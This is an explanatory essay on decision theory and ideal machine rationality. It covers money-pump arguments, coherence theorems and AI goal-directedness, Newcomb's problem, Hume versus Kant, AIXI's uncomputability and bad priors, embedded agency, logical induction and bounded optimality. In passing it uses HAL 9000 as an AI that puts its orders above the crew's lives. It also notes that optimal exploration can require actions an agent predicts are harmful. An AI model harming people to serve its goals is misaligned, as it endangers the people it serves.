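Many people prefer Lottery 1 to Lottery 2 because it makes them rich for certain. Many of the same people prefer Lottery 4 to Lottery 3 because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. But the two choices differ only in the last column, where Lotteries 1 and 2 pay the same as each other, and so do Lotteries 3 and 4.

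No utility function fits both preferences. Writing $u(5)$, $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ for the utilities of the prizes, the first preference requires

$$u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(1) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

which simplifies to $0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$. The second preference requires

$$0.10\,u(5) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0)$$

which simplifies to $0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1)$, the exact opposite. A dislike of risk does not help, since the contradiction arises whatever numbers go in.

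Gustafsson replies with another money pump, which a simpler case of his illustrates. Someone prefers a sure $1 million to a coin toss for $3 million, but she also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Suppose she holds the one-in-three chance as a two-stage ticket. She has a two-in-three chance of passing the first stage, and if she passes, she gets a coin toss for the $3 million. A trader tells her that if she passes, he will offer her $1 million in place of the toss. She knows she would accept. That would turn her ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less today. So she pays him $1 now to withdraw the offer, although she could have kept the ticket for free by turning him down later.

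She might escape by deciding at the start to refuse the million and then sticking to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson rejects this, arguing that when the time comes she prefers the million all things considered, and that having made a plan gives her no reason to act against that preference. Someone who thinks plans do provide such reasons will not accept his argument. The $1 also buys her protection from her own later choice, which she wants. People who keep cigarettes out of the house for similar protection do not usually think they are being exploited. The money pump against independence is therefore less convincing than the one against circular preferences.

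Another way to defend the popular choices is to say that winning nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than simply winning nothing, because it comes with regret. If so, two of the cells marked $0 hold different outcomes, and the popular choices are consistent. Gustafsson, who defends the formal theory, warns that if people may split outcomes as finely as they like, every possible sequence of choices is rational. He would count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. He accepts that restricting what people may rationally care about goes beyond a purely formal decision theory, which was supposed to place no limits on an agent's values.

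The defence of the continuity axiom is weaker. Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers two candy bars to one but would not accept any chance of sudden death to get the second. Such a person would pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of one in a trillion, and the same sum to remove a risk of one in a trillion trillions. This looks foolish, but Gustafsson calls the argument only "almost" a money pump, because the trader always bears a tiny risk of having to deliver. A HAL that cared a little about the crew but put its orders absolutely first would violate continuity in the same way.

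### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that a person's preferences can be incomplete even though she has to do something when given two options. Suppose she can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make her prefer that pot. But she may well still have no preference. She then has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which makes her preferences incomplete. She can still pick one, but her choice will be arbitrary.

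A trader can try to exploit the gap by offering her the album for her egg, then offering the egg back for the album and $1. She has no preference against either trade, so she may accept both, and she will then have paid $1 for her own egg. Thornley proposes to stop this with a rule against choosing any option that is worse, by your own preferences, than one you have already turned down. She has already turned down keeping the egg for free, so under this rule she will not pay $1 to get it back. She keeps the album, and this goes against none of her preferences because she never preferred the egg minus $1 to the album. The rule protects her from every pump of this kind if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can reason back from the last one.

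Thornley criticised an argument common among writers on AI safety. They claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes pick a dominated strategy, one that is worse in some way the agent cares about and better in none. They concluded that advanced AI would maximise expected utility, because it would avoid such blunders. Thornley went through the theorems they cited and found that none proves the claim about dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. Dutch book theorems constrain beliefs but not preferences. The Complete Class Theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

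Gustafsson had already built a pump for completeness that does not depend on carelessness. The owner of the egg hears four offers, one after another:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1 as well.

Accepting any offer ends the dealing, and refusing all four leaves her with the egg for free. She is cautious, and never takes a path that might turn out worse than the alternative and cannot turn out better. If she reached the fourth offer, she might accept or refuse it. Refusing the third therefore risks leaving her with the album minus $1, and cannot get her anything she prefers to the album, so she would accept the album. At the second offer she would be choosing between the album and the egg minus $2, and might choose either. Refusing the first offer thus risks leaving her with the egg minus $2, and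 cannot get her anything she prefers to the egg minus $1, so she accepts the first offer and pays the dollar.

Thornley's rule blocks this pump as well. Once the agent has refused to pay $1, she will not pay $2, and once she has refused a free swap, she will not pay for one, so she can safely turn down the first offer. Gustafsson would object that the rule makes her consider past options. The free swap is gone by the fourth offer, and in his view only the options still open should count.

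Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, whereas Thornley asks what an advanced machine would do, so they are partly answering different questions. Even if Gustafsson is right that nothing obliges an agent to follow the rule, an agent that dislikes losing money has good reason to adopt it, and if it does, the money pump doesn't show that the machine would have complete preferences. A reader who commented on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong and wanted a stronger case against completeness and against other routes to the same conclusion. The complaint about the title is mostly about wording. The theorems exist, but the step from "avoids sure losses" to "maximises expected utility" needs extra assumptions.

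Thornley is right that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms, in their full form, assume completeness. But the money pumps against circular preferences and the Allais choices don't assume it, so giving up completeness does not protect people with those preferences, such as the candidate who keeps cycling through the dean's three contracts.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Suppose, however, that an agent does satisfy every axiom. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that this fact alone says very little about what it will do. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), he takes an agent's complete policy, meaning the action it would take after every possible history $h$ of events, and defines

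$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so whatever the agent does, it maximises $U$ perfectly. The same trick works for the candidate in the dean's office. If she values the history in which she pays for three swaps and ends where she began, her $3 was well spent. A robot that twitches at random moments also perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards twitching at exactly those moments.

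This takes the problem of splitting outcomes to its limit. The axioms rule out behaviour only once someone has specified what the agent's preferences are about. Going in circles is a mistake if her preferences are about how many dollars she has at the end of the day, but no observable behaviour is a mistake if they may be about the whole history of the world. Shah used this point to argue that consistency alone does not require a very intelligent machine to pursue a goal in the world.

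Defenders of the axioms mostly accept the construction but doubt its importance. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as technically sound but argues that it misses a real connection between consistency and pursuing goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the old reasoning still shows a pressure toward pursuing goals. Others add that many systems are trained by rewarding results, which would remove a preference for running in circles. That seems right, but it is a claim about training, and experiments are needed to show whether more capable systems do become more consistent.

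### Newcomb's problem

People who agree on an agent's goals and on maximizing expected utility can still disagree about which act is rational. In a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before you choose. If it is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while people who take both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theorists, who treat a choice as evidence about what the box contains, take only the closed box. Causal decision theorists take both, arguing that the choice can't change the contents and that,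 whatever they are, taking both gets you $1,000 more. Nozick found that almost everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, but that they split almost evenly between the two. The two camps put different probabilities into the same formula. Evidential theorists use the probability of an outcome given the act, while causal theorists use the probability that the act would bring it about. A perfectly rational Vulcan would have to use one of these probabilities, and the four axioms do not determine which.

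### Does reason supply goals?

The axioms, like the expected-utility formula, do not specify an agent's goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that someone can rank three pizza toppings in any of six orders and still avoid paying for a series of trades that ends with the topping they started with.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason discovers facts and finds means to ends, but cannot set the ends themselves. Those come from the passions, by which he meant desires and feelings. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Such a preference may be monstrous, but it involves no false belief or bad inference.

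Immanuel Kant argued in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that reason itself forbids some ways of acting, whatever the agent wants. His test is whether the agent could will that everyone act on the same principle. A man fails this test if he borrows money by promising to repay it when he does not intend to. If everyone did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and his own plan could not work. He relies on the practice of promising while making an exception of himself, which Kant considered a kind of contradiction in the will. The test applies to every rational being, human or not.

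The dispute is over whether someone who disregards this test has made an error of reasoning. The false promiser knows that others mostly keep their word, and he relies on it. His beliefs are true, his preferences may satisfy all four axioms, and no trader can pump money out of him. A Humean concludes that he is wicked but rational. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard has answered that the Humean also needs a rule that desire alone cannot supply, namely that anyone who wills an end ought to take the means to it. If reason can require that much, its authority does not come only from people's desires. This is a fair challenge to Hume, but it does not show that reason also requires honesty.

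The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is a modern view related to Hume's. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis does not depend on Hume being right about reason. A Kantian can call a brilliant planner with a monstrous goal irrational and still agree that someone could build one.

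On Hume's view, a mind that ran on logic alone could work out what follows from what, but it would have no reason to prefer one result to another, or even to begin the calculation. Spock defends the ship, explores planets and tries to be efficient, so his goals must come from something other than logic. On Kant's view, a purely rational mind would refuse to deceive the crew or to kill them for convenience, and any other perfectly rational mind would agree. But reason alone would still not settle everyday choices, such as whether to carry an umbrella.

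HAL's builders therefore could not have relied on its intelligence to keep the astronauts alive. If Hume is right, they had to give HAL that goal themselves. On Kant's view, a fully rational HAL would have spared the crew, but HAL could have been skilled at running a spaceship without being rational in Kant's sense.

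## Could any machine be perfectly rational?

The four axioms constrain an agent's preferences, but a machine also needs probabilities and a method for working out what to do. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter supplied both in 2000 with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that learns and plans optimally over every world that a computer program could generate. No computer can run AIXI, and Hutter later helped to prove that some versions of it would behave very badly even if a computer could run them.

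### An ideal agent in one formula

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) points out that a program with unlimited computing power could easily play perfect chess by checking every possible game. But computing power alone would not produce a machine that can drive a car, because nobody has stated that problem exactly. Hutter proposes AIXI as an exact statement of the whole problem of intelligence.

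In each cycle $k$, AIXI takes an action $a_k$, then receives an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. It tries to collect as much reward as it can by the end of its last cycle, $m$. The rewards serve as utilities and come from outside AIXI, so its reasoning doesn't determine what earns a reward.

AIXI starts with no information about what kind of world it is in. It assumes that some computer program produces its observations and rewards, and it considers every possible program. It discards any program that would have produced something different from what it has seen. Each remaining program $q$ gets a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. A ten-bit program, for example, has a weight of $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. AIXI therefore gives more weight to simpler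 explanations but keeps every one that fits its experience.

Suppose that only two programs remain, with lengths of 10 and 13 bits. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so AIXI's credence in it is 8/9 and its credence in the other is 1/9. In each cycle AIXI can press one of two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 under both programs. The right button gives 0 under the shorter program and 5 under the longer one. AIXI can press left every time, or try right once and then stay with whichever button gives more reward.

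| Presses remaining | Expected reward, left every time | Expected reward, right first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.44 |
| 10 | 10 | 13.56 |

AIXI experiments when the information is likely to gain it at least as much reward as the experiment loses. With one press remaining, it presses left. With three or more, it tries right, because it will probably lose only one press's reward and might gain 4 on every press.

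Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and the last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce a given history. The square bracket contains the reward AIXI would still collect in that history. The alternating maxima and sums represent AIXI's planning. It averages over what might happen in each future cycle, assumes it will then pick the best action, and repeats this to the end of its life. The "arg max" at the front selects the first action of the best plan.

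A Vulcan would start from logic, but logic has no special place in AIXI's formula. Hutter expects AIXI would learn to reason logically if that helped it collect reward, and he treats deduction as an ideal limit for cases with almost no uncertainty.

### Why no computer can run it

To calculate the last sum, AIXI has to identify the programs that would reproduce its history. Some programs run for ever without producing the next observation, and no procedure can identify all of them, for the same reason that no checker can predict which programs finish. A computer could run every program for longer and longer, adding each program's weight when its output matched the history. The total would rise towards the true value, but the computer could not calculate how much was still missing.

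This might be tolerable if the machine's choices eventually settled. Mathematicians call a quantity limit computable if a program's successive guesses approach the right answer, even if the program can't tell how close they are. Hutter described AIXI in 2012 as limit computable. But in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI, as Hutter had usually defined it with an endless future, is not limit computable.

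Ties are one obstacle. With two presses remaining, the two plans in the table are worth exactly the same. A computer that keeps refining its estimates might first get 2.001 and 1.999, then 1.9999 and 2.0001, so its preferred button could keep changing. Another obstacle is that the usual definition counts only futures in which the world never stops, and running a program for a finite time can't confirm that it will never stop. Leike and Hutter avoided both problems by changing that part of the definition and accepting any action whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best. The result is limit computable, but a machine that follows it still can't determine when its current guess is good enough to act on.

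### An agent that never explores

AIXI's initial weights are its prior, its credences before it has any evidence. They depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. This matters little for a machine that only predicts a computable sequence, since changing the language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such limit exists for AIXI.

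Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". It uses any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as "always press left", and a world that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first disobedience. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell. They show how to construct a language in which such a world gets nearly all the weight. If AIXI starts with a credence of 99% in that world, shares the other 1% among all the usual worlds, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then disobeying has an expected reward of at most 0.01 per cycle. AIXI obeys as long as it expects more than that from obeying.

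Because the dogmatic AIXI always obeys, it can't tell the threatening world from the usual ones. Its observations favour neither, so by Bayes' theorem its credence in the threatening world stays at 99% for ever. Unlike Spock when he calls something impossible, it has a positive credence in every alternative, so evidence could change its mind. But it never takes the action that would provide that evidence.

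Leike and Hutter apply this to a simple guessing task, in which AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, it follows a rule that gets only every third bit right, although tossing a coin would get half of them right. This AIXI has consistent credences, updates them correctly and maximises expected reward. Hutter had also proposed, with Shane Legg, a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable worlds, weighted by the same kind of prior. Because of this weighting, there is a language in which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy on that measure.

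Leike and Hutter call these languages unnatural, but they know of no principled way to exclude them. One could require a language to be easy to translate into a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Their theorem shows that perfect reasoning does not produce sensible behaviour from every starting point, though it leaves open whether an AIXI with an ordinary prior would act sensibly.

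Extra exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its credence in that hypothesis, and acts for a while as if it were true. A dogmatic agent that did this would sooner or later disobey and discover that hell does not exist. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi include random exploratory actions among behaviours that look irrational but can increase reward.

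Exploration is dangerous when mistakes are permanent. Hutter describes a pair of worlds in which the first action settles everything. In one, action 1 gives a reward of 1 for ever and action 0 gives nothing for ever. In the other, the rewards are reversed. No agent can do well in both, and experimenting doesn't help because the first action can't be undone. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent that explores enough to approach optimal behaviour, on average, in every computable world. To do so, it has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can even meet that standard by entering a trap, where every action is equally bad and therefore optimal.

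### Cut-down versions

Hutter also designed AIXI*tl*, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of up to $l$ bits and runs each one for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Each program chooses actions and estimates how much reward it will earn. AIXI*tl* uses a program only if it can prove that the program never overestimates its reward, and it then follows the one with the highest estimate.

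The computation takes time on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. Limiting programs to 300 bits, less than 40 characters of ordinary text, still leaves about $10^{90}$ of them, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Useful programs are much longer, and each extra bit doubles the computation time.

A faster computer would not remove the dependence on the prior. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), constructs a "Gödel prior" under which AIXI*tl* never acts. The prior is named after Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent system of proof powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. An agent that acts only on what it can prove is vulnerable to such gaps.

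*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presented the first approximation of AIXI that ordinary computers could handle. Its agent uses a restricted family of predictive models in place of all programs, and it samples possible futures instead of examining every one. It learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. These results show that AIXI can inspire a working program, but they don't show that the program inherits AIXI's guarantees, which depend on considering every possible world.

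### A hundred yes-or-no facts

Much of AIXI's trouble comes from its ambition to cope with any computable world. Suppose that a machine has to keep track of only 100 yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is raining, whether the antenna works and whether Bowman is awake. The most direct way to store its beliefs is a table with a probability for every combination of answers. Two facts need four entries, and ten facts need 1,024. For 100 facts the number is

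$$2^{100} = (2^{10})^{10} \approx (10^3)^{10} = 10^{30}$$

A computer that read a billion entries a second would need about 40 trillion years to read the table once, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe, and adding a 101st fact would double that time.

Most facts have little to do with one another, so a Bayesian network can represent them in a diagram that links each fact only to the few others that directly influence it. If each of the 100 facts depends directly on at most three others, the network needs at most eight probabilities per fact, or 800 in all. The machine can in principle calculate any entry in the full table from these probabilities.

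Storage is then easy, but answering questions may still be hard. In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast for every network would therefore also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Researchers have looked for such a method for decades, and most believe that none exists.

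Cooper's proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to determine whether any setting of a row of switches satisfies a list of conditions. In the network, a coin toss sets each switch, each condition has its own fact, and a final fact is true if all the conditions hold. The probability of the final fact is above 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who can compute that probability can solve the puzzle.

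Approximate answers are not always easier to compute. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that it is NP-hard to estimate the probability of one fact given another with a guaranteed error of less than 50 percentage points. A machine can guarantee an error of no more than 50 points by answering "50%" to every question.

Both theorems concern the worst case. If most computer scientists are right about NP-hard problems, the theorems rule out a method that is fast on every network, but many networks are easy. Exact calculation is quick when the links form a tree. In 1997 Dagum and Luby published a fast approximation method for networks whose conditional probabilities all stay well away from 0, so the hard cases involve facts that are nearly or completely certain given others, as in the logic puzzle. The theorems don't show that a machine must reason badly about the weather or an antenna.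 Nor do they show that people have an advantage over machines, because nobody has shown that people can solve the hard cases either. But the definition of perfect rationality makes no exception for hard cases, so a machine that handles only the easy ones doesn't meet it.

### Knowing every theorem

The usual rules of probability require a reasoner to give every logical truth a credence of 1, which philosophers call logical omniscience. The factors of 8,633 follow from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner is already certain that they are 89 and 97. It is also certain of the factors of the 600-digit numbers used to protect bank transactions, and of every theorem that mathematicians will ever prove. No program can meet this requirement for all of arithmetic.

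The requirement also rules out learning by thinking. A mathematician might be 80% confident of a conjecture and become certain after a year's work on a proof. By the usual rules, her initial 80% was a mistake. Conditionalization, which governs how credences respond to evidence, doesn't explain the change, because she has made no new observation of the world.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard that a computer can meet. They imagine a market in mathematical statements, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The machine sets the prices, which are its credences, and revises them each day as it proves more theorems. The traders are all the programs that can work out their trades reasonably quickly. The machine meets the standard if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

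This is a relaxed form of the Dutch book argument. Perfectly consistent credences protect an agent from every bookmaker, even one who has worked out all of mathematics, whereas a logical inductor only has to stop fast bookmakers from exploiting it indefinitely.

The weaker standard still has strong consequences. Suppose a fast program prints a stream of theorems whose proofs get longer and longer. If the machine kept pricing them at $0.50, a trader could buy every one and get rich, so the prices must approach $1, often long before the machine has found the proofs. Where no fast program can find a pattern, the credences become sensible guesses. For example, the machine's credence that a distant digit of π it has not yet calculated is a 7 should approach 10%.

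Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the standard, which shows that a computer can have reasonable uncertainty about mathematics. But the algorithm is far too slow to use. Its guarantees concern the long run, with no useful limit on how long the machine may hold foolish or inconsistent beliefs first, so designers can't rely on it to make a machine's beliefs good in the short run.

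### A model that contains the modeller

AIXI stands outside the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect anything in the game to alter her brain. A real computer is part of the world and can overheat, lose power or be taken apart. If AIXI were in HAL 9000's place, it would have no hypothesis in which Bowman changed how it makes decisions by removing its modules.

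In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant call an agent "embedded" if it is part of its world. They explain that an agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of everything and think through the consequences of every action. An embedded agent can't, because a complete model of the world would include the agent, so it would have to be at least as large as the agent itself.

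A program can contain a copy of its own code, but a full model of itself would also have to include the changing contents of its memory, and the model is part of those contents. If a machine with a billion bits of memory used all of them to record its own state, it would have none left for the rest of the world. It can keep a rough model of itself, as people do, but then it lacks the complete set of possibilities to which a perfect reasoner is supposed to assign credences.

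Other agents cause a related problem. AIXI considers only worlds that a program can generate, and no program can generate AIXI's own behaviour. Its hypotheses therefore exclude any world that contains a second AIXI, and its guarantees do not apply in such a world.

Wyeth and Hutter tested the simplest repair, which is to let AIXI treat its own actions as part of the data that some program produces. They gave this version, called joint AIXI, an extremely easy world in which the reward in each cycle equals the action, 0 or 1. Yet they proved that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on the right answer. No program could print this sequence, and an adversary has to choose it. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence itself, and a small correction to its probabilities lets it learn any world without randomness. The result is therefore a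 warning about an obvious design, but it doesn't prove that the design fails in practice.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer an approach based on reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle, and it avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random. An AIXI with access to one can include itself and its equals among its hypotheses. Such an oracle is limit computable, which means a program can approach its answers over time. The approach removes the contradiction in the idea of a perfect reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, but the reasoner still needs unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

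### Does getting closer to the ideal help?

Defenders of the ideal can accept all of this and still use perfect rationality as a standard, as engineers use the frictionless surface. The comparison holds only if small departures from the ideal have small effects. As engineers polish a surface, the motion of a block sliding across it gets closer to what the frictionless calculation predicts. Similarly, an agent would have to act better as it became more like a perfect reasoner.

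Bringing a machine's reasoning closer to perfect rationality often doesn't make it perform better. Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that would eventually find the perfect move but might take $10^{50}$ times too long. Its reasoning is closer to the ideal than that of a program that looks a few moves ahead and guesses, but it runs out of time and loses every game.

Correcting a single mistake can also lead to a worse decision, even when thinking takes no time or effort. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance of rain and shows that the walker's umbrella is reliable. With her original utilities of 10, 5 and 0, she should take it. But she mistakenly puts the chance of rain at 80% and thinks the umbrella will fail half the time when it rains.

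| Her beliefs | Value she expects from taking it | Value she expects from leaving it | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors | 3 | 2 | Take it |
| Only the rain error corrected | 3.5 | 4 | Leave it |
| Both corrected | 5 | 4 | Take it |

Her two errors cancel out, so when she corrects only the first, her beliefs fit the evidence better but her choice gets worse. Economists call this the problem of the second best. If an agent can't satisfy every condition of an ideal, satisfying one more may not be an improvement.

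Perfect reasoners can also do worse together than limited ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get $3 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and the other player gets nothing. If they play exactly 100 rounds, both defect in the last round, because defecting pays more whatever the other does. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the start. Perfect reasoners who know they face each other end up with $100 each, although steady cooperation would have earned them $300 each. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that players with sufficiently limited memory can reach a stable and essentially cooperative arrangement. A single player would not necessarily gain by becoming less rational, since the loss comes from both players reasoning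 this way and expecting it of each other.

A defender can answer that these examples use the ideal to measure how much each choice loses. We know that the walker with one error chooses badly because the standard calculation gives her choice a value of 4 when she could have had 5. This is a good defence of expected utility as a way to score choices. Getting closer to the ideal on this measure is better by definition, because it just means losing less expected utility. But knowing the score isn't enough to work out which changes to a program will raise it, and the examples show that copying more of the ideal's reasoning doesn't reliably do so. For AIXI even the score is uncertain, because it depends on the prior.

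Leike and Hutter suggest that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. Perfect chess easily meets this requirement but gives a programmer little help, because the computation, though finite, would take far too long. Russell and Subramanian suspect, but admit they have not proved, that programs designed to find the perfect answer eventually are a poor starting point for building machines that have to act in time. They would search directly for the program that performs best on a given machine, a standard they call bounded optimality.

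## What is the best way to think when thinking has a cost?

Attempts to build the cost of thinking into a standard of rationality began before bounded optimality. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI, objected to economic models on the grounds that real people and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, these models assumed an agent that knows all its options, foresees the consequences of each, and can solve the often very complex problem of finding the best one. Theories that weaken or drop these assumptions are called theories of bounded rationality.

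### Good enough

Simon's main proposal was satisficing, which means setting an aspiration level and taking the first option that reaches it, without looking for the best one.

The right level depends on the time and money it takes to keep looking. Suppose a woman is hunting for a flat and scores each one from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Each viewing takes time and bus fares worth 2 points to her. If she has found a flat that scores 80, the next one has a 20% chance of being better, by 10 points on average. Another viewing would therefore gain her an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, which equals the value of the time and fares, so 80 is the right level.

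| Her rule | Average viewings | Average score | Average score minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first flat | 1 | 50 | 48 |
| Take the first flat above 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| Take the first flat above 99 | 100 | 99.5 | −100.5 |

The perfectionist gets the nicest flat but the worst overall result once the effort of searching is counted. This calculation adjusts only the aspiration level, though, and leaves the rest of the search procedure fixed. The woman might do better by reading the advertisements first and skipping most of the viewings. Russell and Subramanian make the same complaint about Simon's work in general, that researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems but had no general method for designing the agent.

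### The value of one more second

In 1971 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on German naval codes with Alan Turing, defined "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I was the older ideal of maximising as if thinking had no cost. Good also has a small connection with HAL, because he went to Hollywood briefly in 1967 to advise Kubrick on scientific issues in the filming of *2001*, according to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009). The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, suggests that his 1965 writings on intelligent machines made him the obvious person to ask.

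A small example shows how type II rationality works. A chess player is choosing between two moves that look worth 10 and 9. Another second of thought costs her 0.3, because she may need that second later. It has a 20% chance of showing that the second move is really worth 12, in which case she will switch. Otherwise she will play the first move as planned. If she thinks, she can expect

$$0.2 \times 12 + 0.8 \times 10 - 0.3 = 10.1$$

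which is better than the 10 she gets by moving at once. If the chance falls to 5%, she can expect

$$0.05 \times 12 + 0.95 \times 10 - 0.3 = 9.8$$

and she should stop thinking and move. The balance tips at 15%, where the expected gain of 0.15 × 2 equals the cost.

The value of computation is the difference between what she can expect with the extra thought and without it. Thinking helps because she can switch to the second move if it turns out to be better and otherwise keep her first choice. She has no reason to expect the second move to turn out better than her estimate on average, because that estimate of 9 already allows for the 20% chance of 12, which means the move must be worth 8.25 on average in the other cases. If no possible result could change her choice, the extra second would be wasted, however much she learned about the position.

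If thinking cost nothing, its value could never be negative. This resembles the principle, also named after Good, that a rational agent never turns down free information. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, gives the usual defence, that any apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning, and once that cost is counted, the agent faces an ordinary trade-off.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) turned the calculation into a working method for games. Their program treats each step of its search as a decision, estimates what the step is worth, and takes the most valuable steps first. To keep the estimates quick to compute, it values each step as if it were the last, which can make it stop too soon. Suppose the best known move is worth 10 and a sacrifice has a 10% chance of being worth 20. Finding out takes two seconds,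 each second subtracts 0.3, and the first second alone settles nothing. The program would value the first second at −0.3 and stop. But the two seconds together are worth 0.1 × (20 − 10) − 0.6 = 0.4, so it should continue.

### From single actions to whole programs

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards, of which type II rationality is roughly the third.

| Standard | What it demands | The difficulty |
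|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | The best action at every instant | Working out the action takes time |
| Calculative rationality | The action that was best when thinking began, however late it comes | The answer may come far too late to use |
| Metalevel rationality | The best combination of thinking and action for each decision | Choosing what to think about also takes time |
| Bounded optimality | The best program for the machine | Somebody has to find the program |

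Later lists differ slightly. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi follow one that has Simon's bounded rationality in place of the metalevel kind.

Bounded optimality has a short definition. Let $M$ be a machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of all programs that it can run. Let $\mathbf{E}$ be a set of environments, each with a probability $p(E)$, and let $U$ score everything that happens in an environment from start to finish. The value of a program $l$ is its average score when it runs on that machine:

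$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\,U(\text{what happens when } l \text{ runs on } M \text{ in } E)$$

A bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the highest value:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

The downside of thinking longer doesn't appear as a separate term because $U$ already includes it. For example, a chess program that runs out of time gets the score for a lost game.

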